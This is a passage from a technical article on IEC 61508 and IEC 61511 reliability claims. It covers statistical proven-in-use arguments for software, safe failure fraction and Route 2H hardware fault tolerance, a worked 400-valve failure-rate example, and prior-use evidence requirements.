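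They also doubt that a million copies running for one hour are equivalent to one copy running for a million hours. This objection applies to field data. For example, a 32-bit timer that counts milliseconds overflows after about 50 days. If every factory restarts its controllers each weekend, 2,000 units could accumulate 52.6 million hours without a single timer overflow.

In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) replies that these examples break the rules of the method. The engineer must first define a trial, with a fixed starting state, a triggering input and an outcome. The counter carries information from one run to the next, so the runs are not independent. In the leap-year case, the date is an input, and a record without 29 February provides no evidence about that date. Littlewood and Strigini likewise call the leap-year case a textbook mistake in sampling,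 and note that they published guidance on software with internal memory in 1997.

The replies are right about the mathematics, but a supplier can't detect the counter from 65,535 successful runs. Seeing that the runs are not independent requires knowing how the program works, and a Route 2S supplier may not have the source code. Ladkin and Littlewood themselves say that operating history is rarely sufficient without knowledge of the software's design. Daniels and Tudor accept that a constant failure probability may be reasonable for a simple interlock that keeps no memory, which could describe a well-isolated guard function.

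Both sides agree that testing cannot demonstrate the lowest failure rates in advance. Littlewood and Strigini argued this in 1993, and Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion that year. Aviation authorities expect catastrophic failures to have a probability of around 10⁻⁹ or less. If that is read as a rate per hour, 95% confidence would require 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. With 1,000 test rigs, that would take about 340 years. An airline fleet would collect that much evidence only after passengers had relied on the software for decades.

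Statistical testing can demonstrate more modest targets. The software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands, because a separate hard-wired system backed it up. According to Littlewood and Strigini, engineers eventually demonstrated this with high confidence by statistical testing. By the rule above, 4,600 tests without a failure would demonstrate it at 99% confidence.

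Daniels and Tudor prefer formal verification, better requirements and the development methods in the aviation standard DO-178C, which does not accept software failure rates. They write that software developed to the preceding version, DO-178B, has never caused the loss of an airliner in passenger service by failing to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini answer that this is itself an imprecise statistical argument. Completing it would require showing that most of these systems achieved 10⁻⁹ and that the standard was the reason.

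Tudor, in the same mailing-list thread, wanted the subject removed from IEC 61508 or at least a clear disclaimer. Past misuse partly supports him. In his 2016 talk, Ladkin agreed with the aerospace engineers who say that suitable records seldom exist, the assumptions are impractically precise and the method is easy to misuse. But if the statistics were removed, suppliers could still cite long service, and the standard would lose the calculation that shows how little a small fleet can prove.

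### Adding other evidence

Bayesian methods combine operating history with evidence about development. The assessor starts with a prior, which describes what they believed before seeing the record, and updates it with the record. An assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate (a uniform prior) and sees T hours without failure should expect only an even chance of another T hours without failure, which is weak support for a supplier who wants to promise twenty more years.

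A better result needs some reason to think that the software has no dangerous faults. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposes experiments to test a theory that turns such confidence into a cautious prediction of failure-free operation. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) also combine evidence that the software is fault-free with evidence from failure-free operation. These methods are called conservative because they assume the worst failure rate wherever the assessor has no evidence.

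For example, an assessor might be 50% confident that the software is free of dangerous faults. After T failure-free hours, the chance of another T failure-free hours is at least 83%, whatever the failure rate would be if faults exist. With 90% initial confidence, it is at least 97%. The initial confidence is difficult to justify. Good specifications, reviews and formal proofs would help, but a supplier of old software with no development records has little such evidence. This kind of calculation will therefore help most where Route 3S evidence is also available. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) studied the related case of replacing a system with one that people believe to be better, as a supplier does when correcting firmware.

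### The rewritten annex

IEC's February 2025 draft of the third edition renames Annex D "Statistical evaluation techniques for in service software elements". The old title referred to "pre-developed software". According to the draft's contents list, IEC has separated the theory from its practical use and added sections on when past operation is a good guide to the future, examples of difficulties with statistical modelling, and Route 2S claims. Ladkin and Littlewood had found these subjects missing, and Ladkin had intended their project to contribute to a revision.

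The draft replaces the single table by SIL with two, one for failure probability per demand and one for failure probability per hour. Their titles no longer mention SILs. If the tables also omit SILs, the supplier will have to choose a target failure rate explicitly, and the tenfold difference between the two ends of a SIL band will be harder to overlook. The annex remains guidance in the draft.

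## Field data for hardware: Route 2H and prior use

Failure rates are less controversial for hardware than for software, but IEC 61508 still does not let a designer rely on a calculated rate alone. An engineer who used an optimistic failure rate for a shutdown valve could calculate that one valve is enough when the plant needs two. The standard therefore sets a minimum hardware fault tolerance (HFT) for each SIL. Lundteigen compares these minimums to "brake pads" on the calculation. Routes 1H and 2H are alternative ways to determine the minimum HFT.

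### The safe failure fraction

Route 1H starts by sorting elements by complexity. A type A element has well-understood failure modes, behaves predictably when faulty and has dependable failure data. Anything else is type B. Valves and switches without programmed logic are generally type A, while controllers and most smart sensors are type B. The engineer then calculates the safe failure fraction (SFF):

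SFF = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λDD + λDU)

Here λS is the rate of failures that put the device into a safe state, λDD the rate of dangerous failures that its diagnostics detect, and λDU the rate of dangerous failures that they miss. The table gives the highest SIL a subsystem of identical devices can support.

| SFF | Type A, HFT 0 | Type A, HFT 1 | Type A, HFT 2 | Type B, HFT 0 | Type B, HFT 1 | Type B, HFT 2 |
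|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | None | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to under 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to under 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

SFF is a ratio, so a device with more undetected dangerous failures can have a higher SFF. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, warn against using it to compare products. For example, one type A device might fail 1,000 times per billion hours, with 900 of those failures safe or detected, while another fails 50 times, with 25 safe or detected. The first has an SFF of 90% and can serve alone up to SIL 3. The second has an SFF of 50% and can serve alone only at SIL 1, although it has a quarter as many undetected dangerous failures.

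Manufacturers could also inflate the SFF. Before 2010 the formula counted failures that had no effect on the safety function, and some companies added parts to increase the number of these failures, according to *Back to the Basics 19 Route 2H*, an article from the certification company exida. The 2010 edition removed no-effect failures from the formula and introduced Route 2H, which does not use SFF.

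### What Route 2H demands instead

Under Route 2H, the minimum HFT depends only on the SIL and the mode of operation. Lundteigen gives these values, which come from clause 7.4.4.3.1 of Part 2:

| SIL | Low demand | High demand or continuous |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A SIL 2 claim under Route 2H for the cutting machine's high-demand guard function requires two controllers, no matter how good the record of the forty old ones is.

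Type B elements must also have a diagnostic coverage of at least 60%, meaning that their own diagnostics detect at least that share of their dangerous failures. Safe failures do not count, so a device can have a high SFF and still not meet this requirement. For example, an assessment report for the instrument maker PR electronics classifies a solenoid and alarm driver, a type B device with no redundancy, under Route 2H with a coverage of "over 60%".

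Route 2H also requires better data. As exida quotes the clause, failure rates must come from equipment in a similar application and environment, and users must have collected them under a published standard such as IEC 60300-3-2 or ISO 14224. Engineers then weigh the amount of feedback, apply expert judgement and, where necessary, run specific tests. They have to estimate both the average and the uncertainty of each failure rate. In exida's example, engineers cannot take the failure rate of a subsea valve in the North Sea from a valve that handles clean fluid inside a sheltered plant.

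That uncertainty must carry through to the final result. According to PTQ (2024), a refining trade journal, designers must improve the system until they have more than 90% confidence that it meets its target failure measure. The target applies to the whole safety function, including the sensor, controller and valve. Lundteigen describes the usual method, a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a possible failure rate for each device and calculates the function's failure probability. The design passes if at least 90% of the results meet the target. Using a 90% upper bound for every device's failure rate is simpler but usually overstates the function's failure probability.

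The first edition was more lenient. Its final draft (IEC, 1999) required at least 70% confidence in the failure rates used to support a proven-in-use claim, and recommended the same level for component data from industry sources. If no failures have been recorded, raising the confidence level from 70% to 90% nearly doubles the hours needed. But the draft did not count hours from any unit with less than a year in service.

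There is no agreed figure for how much operating experience Route 2H needs. Lundteigen cites a 2020 exida paper that suggests 30 million hours across at least ten applications, which would take 1,000 units about 3.4 years. Exida's *Welcome to the 2H initiative* sets the threshold at a billion unit operating hours, but these are hours for the components within a device. Exida uses its component database to predict failure rates for new devices built from the same parts, so a newly designed device can get a Route 2H classification without a long record of its own. The PR electronics report, for example, takes its rates from an exida component handbook. Component records cover far more hours than one product could collect, but they provide less evidence of how the parts behave together. A buyer should check whether a certificate relies on records of the device or of its components.

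### The records a user needs

In its policy paper, The 61508 Association lists the minimum evidence a user should have, whether the claim is proven in use or prior use:

- a formal system for gathering reliability data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones;
- a way to judge from those data whether the device is good enough for the intended use;
- evidence that the applications are clearly comparable;
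- recorded hours in use;
- evidence of the manufacturer's management, quality and configuration systems;
- firmware revision records;
- proof that someone regularly updates and reviews the data.

Most of this data collection has to begin when the device goes into service. For each valve, the maintenance database needs the model and revision, the installation and removal dates, the fluid, and the result of every test. Without removal dates, a valve that spent two years in a storeroom would add 17,500 hours of failure-free service to the record.

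Whether a failure is safe or dangerous depends on the application. A valve that sticks open is dangerous if its job is to stop the flow, but safe if its job is to relieve pressure. The technician should therefore record what the valve did ("still 30% open after 60 seconds") and leave the classification to someone who knows the safety function. With that description, a later reviewer can also reclassify the failure when the company considers the valve for another duty.

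Regular review matters because a constant failure rate holds only during a component's useful life. According to IEC's 1999 draft, this is often 8 to 12 years, and less for components near their specification limits. Electrolytic capacitors are especially sensitive to temperature. The forty factory controllers have already run for twelve years, so their good record may come from a useful life that is just ending.

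Manufacturers have a harder task than plant users because they depend on customers for the data. Lundteigen adds that a hardware or software upgrade can invalidate earlier field data.

### 400 valves over five years

A chemical company has 400 shutdown valves of one model, all in similar service for five years. Each must close if the pressure gets too high, which happens less than once a year. In yearly proof tests, technicians command each valve to close, and six have failed to do so. Ignoring brief periods out of service, the valves have accumulated 400 × 5 × 8,760 hours of service, or about 17.5 million hours.

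If a valve sticks between tests, the fault stays hidden for half the test interval τ on average, so the average probability of failure on demand is approximately λτ/2. This follows from the average over a test interval in NTNU's university text *Concepts and Requirements*, if every test finds all faults and leaves the valve as good as new. The chi-square formula gives the upper bounds.

| Estimate | Dangerous failures per hour | Average probability of failure on demand |
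|---|---|---|
| Six failures divided by 17.5 million hours | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 70% upper bound | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 90% upper bound | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁻³ |

At 90% confidence, the valve is in the SIL 2 band and uses about a quarter of the 10⁻² limit for a SIL 2 function. The sensor and controller can share the rest. If they need more, testing the valve every six months would halve its share to 1.3 × 10⁻³.

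A single valve also satisfies the architecture rule, since Route 2H allows an HFT of 0 for a low-demand SIL 2 function. Under Route 1H, a type A valve with an SFF below 60% would need a second valve in series. SIL 3 would require two of these valves in series under Route 2H and three under Route 1H, so having the data to use Route 2H reduces the number of valves by one at either level.

A second valve adds less safety than it would if the two failed independently, because the same sticky deposit can jam both. With independent failures, the pair's average probability of failure would be about 9 × 10⁻⁶, which is lower than the standard allows anyone to claim. If one dangerous failure in ten affects both valves, the figure is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, in the SIL 3 band. Buying from two manufacturers would help against a shared design defect, but PTQ points out, in discussing sensors, that devices using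 the same technology will still respond alike to outside disturbances.

All of this depends on the six failures being the only ones that occurred. Suppose instead that the manufacturer counted only the valves that customers sent back. A plant may well scrap a stuck valve because the warranty has expired, or because cleaning off a toxic fluid would cost more than a replacement. The manufacturer then receives an order for a new valve but no record of the failure. If it estimates operating hours from sales, the replacement adds hours and lowers the calculated failure rate.

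| Dangerous failures reported | Actual number | 90% upper bound per hour | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁻³ |
| Two in five | 15 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One in five | 30 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.6 × 10⁻³ |

If one failure in five is reported, the valve alone uses almost the entire SIL 2 allowance. Errors of this size may be common. According to BIC Magazine's *Approved equipment selection creates reliability* (2017), reported values for field devices are generally 3 to 10 times lower than those in actual installations. A tenfold error would put the valve at 2.6 × 10⁻², in the SIL 1 band.

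Proof-test records are a better source than returns because they cover the valves that nobody sends back. They can still miss failures, because a technician who works a valve back and forth before the official test may free a stuck one and then record a pass.

### Prior use in the process industry

The chemical company would normally work to IEC 61511, the process-industry standard for plant owners and system integrators. Clause 11.5.2.1 accepts devices that comply with Parts 2 and 3 of IEC 61508, devices with suitable evidence of prior use, or a combination. According to ProcessOnline's *Proven in prior use*, the end user usually makes the prior-use case and gets little detailed guidance from the standards.

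EEMUA's *Prior use*, a definition from an association of equipment users, requires enough verifiable experience from "very similar applications". A user with that experience need not show that the manufacturer followed IEC 61508's techniques for avoiding systematic faults. The case is narrower than a supplier's proven-in-use claim, which has to hold for customers the supplier may never meet, because a plant needs to justify a device only for its own conditions.

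The user may draw on field evidence from ordinary control equipment as well as safety equipment. ABB's *Is it safe* recommends recording evidence from both, together with the manufacturer's quality management and the volume of experience, as a "Justification for use" in the design file. Control service is good evidence for a pressure transmitter, because operators watch its readings all day and are likely to notice a fault. It is weaker evidence for a shutdown valve, because a control valve moves constantly, whereas a shutdown valve may stand still for months and then stick.

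Familiarity alone does not meet the requirement. exida's *What is prior use justification how to achieve it* also calls for a failure-modes analysis, or design analysis and testing, to cover random hardware failures. Because exida offers functional safety services, it has an interest in giving this advice. The advice is still reasonable, since six failures can reveal at most six ways for a valve to fail, and an analysis of the design may find others.

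The industry disagrees about how much weight a user's experience deserves compared with a certificate. Siemens' *Choosing Functional Safety Field Instrumentation* (2022) describes colleagues who dismissed certification as a vendors' "ploy" and trusted only field data. It also reports that an engineering firm found design flaws leading to dangerous failures in up to 30% of the instruments it analysed. Siemens has a commercial interest because it sells instruments, but if the firm's figure is close to typical, users have reason to worry about flaws that their own plants have not yet triggered.

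Programmable devices face additional conditions, which depend on how much freedom the user has to program them:

| Type of programming | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A smart transmitter whose range the user can set | Prior use, with the extra conditions of clause 11.5.4 |
| Limited variability | A controller that the user programs with ready-made function blocks | Prior use, with the extra conditions of clause 11.5.5 |
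| Full variability | Function blocks written in a general language such as C | Development under Part 3 of IEC 61508 |

Kenexis, a process-safety consultancy, says in its podcast that the extra conditions go beyond the general justification in clause 11.5.3. BIC Magazine reports that controllers must be safety-certified for SIL 3.

The second edition of IEC 61511 (2016) tightened the record-keeping requirements. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* (Derbyshire, 2016) describes a new clause, 11.5.3.3, that requires users to identify each prior-use device by revision number and control any changes to it. If the manufacturer alters the device, the user must evaluate the change and justify relying on the old evidence. The edition also has stricter rules on the source of reliability data, because engineers had been quoting failure rates without saying where they came from. During operation,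 users must now collect data on demands and reliability and periodically repeat their functional safety assessments.

The same edition aligned the minimum HFT with Route 2H. Under the first edition, the requirements of IEC 61511 and IEC 61508 differed, and designers claimed compliance with whichever standard their function could meet. Plant users can now apply Route 2H's minimums under either standard, though Route 1H remains available, according to PR electronics' summary of the rules.

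### The software inside the device

Many modern valves have a smart positioner, a small computer that moves the valve and monitors its position. If the 400 valves had them, the 17.5 million hours would still support a failure rate for the springs, seals and other physical parts, but would not show that the firmware meets SIL 2. Lundteigen and Rausand explain that the lowest of hardware, software and systematic integrity limits the claim, so a valve with SIL 2 hardware and SIL 1 software can support only SIL 1.

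A second valve with the same positioner would share any firmware fault, even though the subsystem nominally has an HFT of 1. If the firmware ignored a close command that arrived during its self-test, the yearly proof tests might never catch the fault, because technicians would probably wait for the self-test to finish before sending the command.

Failure records can also mix random and systematic failures. If one of the six valves failed because its positioner froze, and a restart got it working again, the engineer should not simply count this as another random failure. Every positioner with that firmware has the same fault, including any identical replacement, so the manufacturer has to find and correct it. The corrected firmware then needs its own justification under Route 1S, 2S or 3S, but the operating hours already recorded for the valve body still count.
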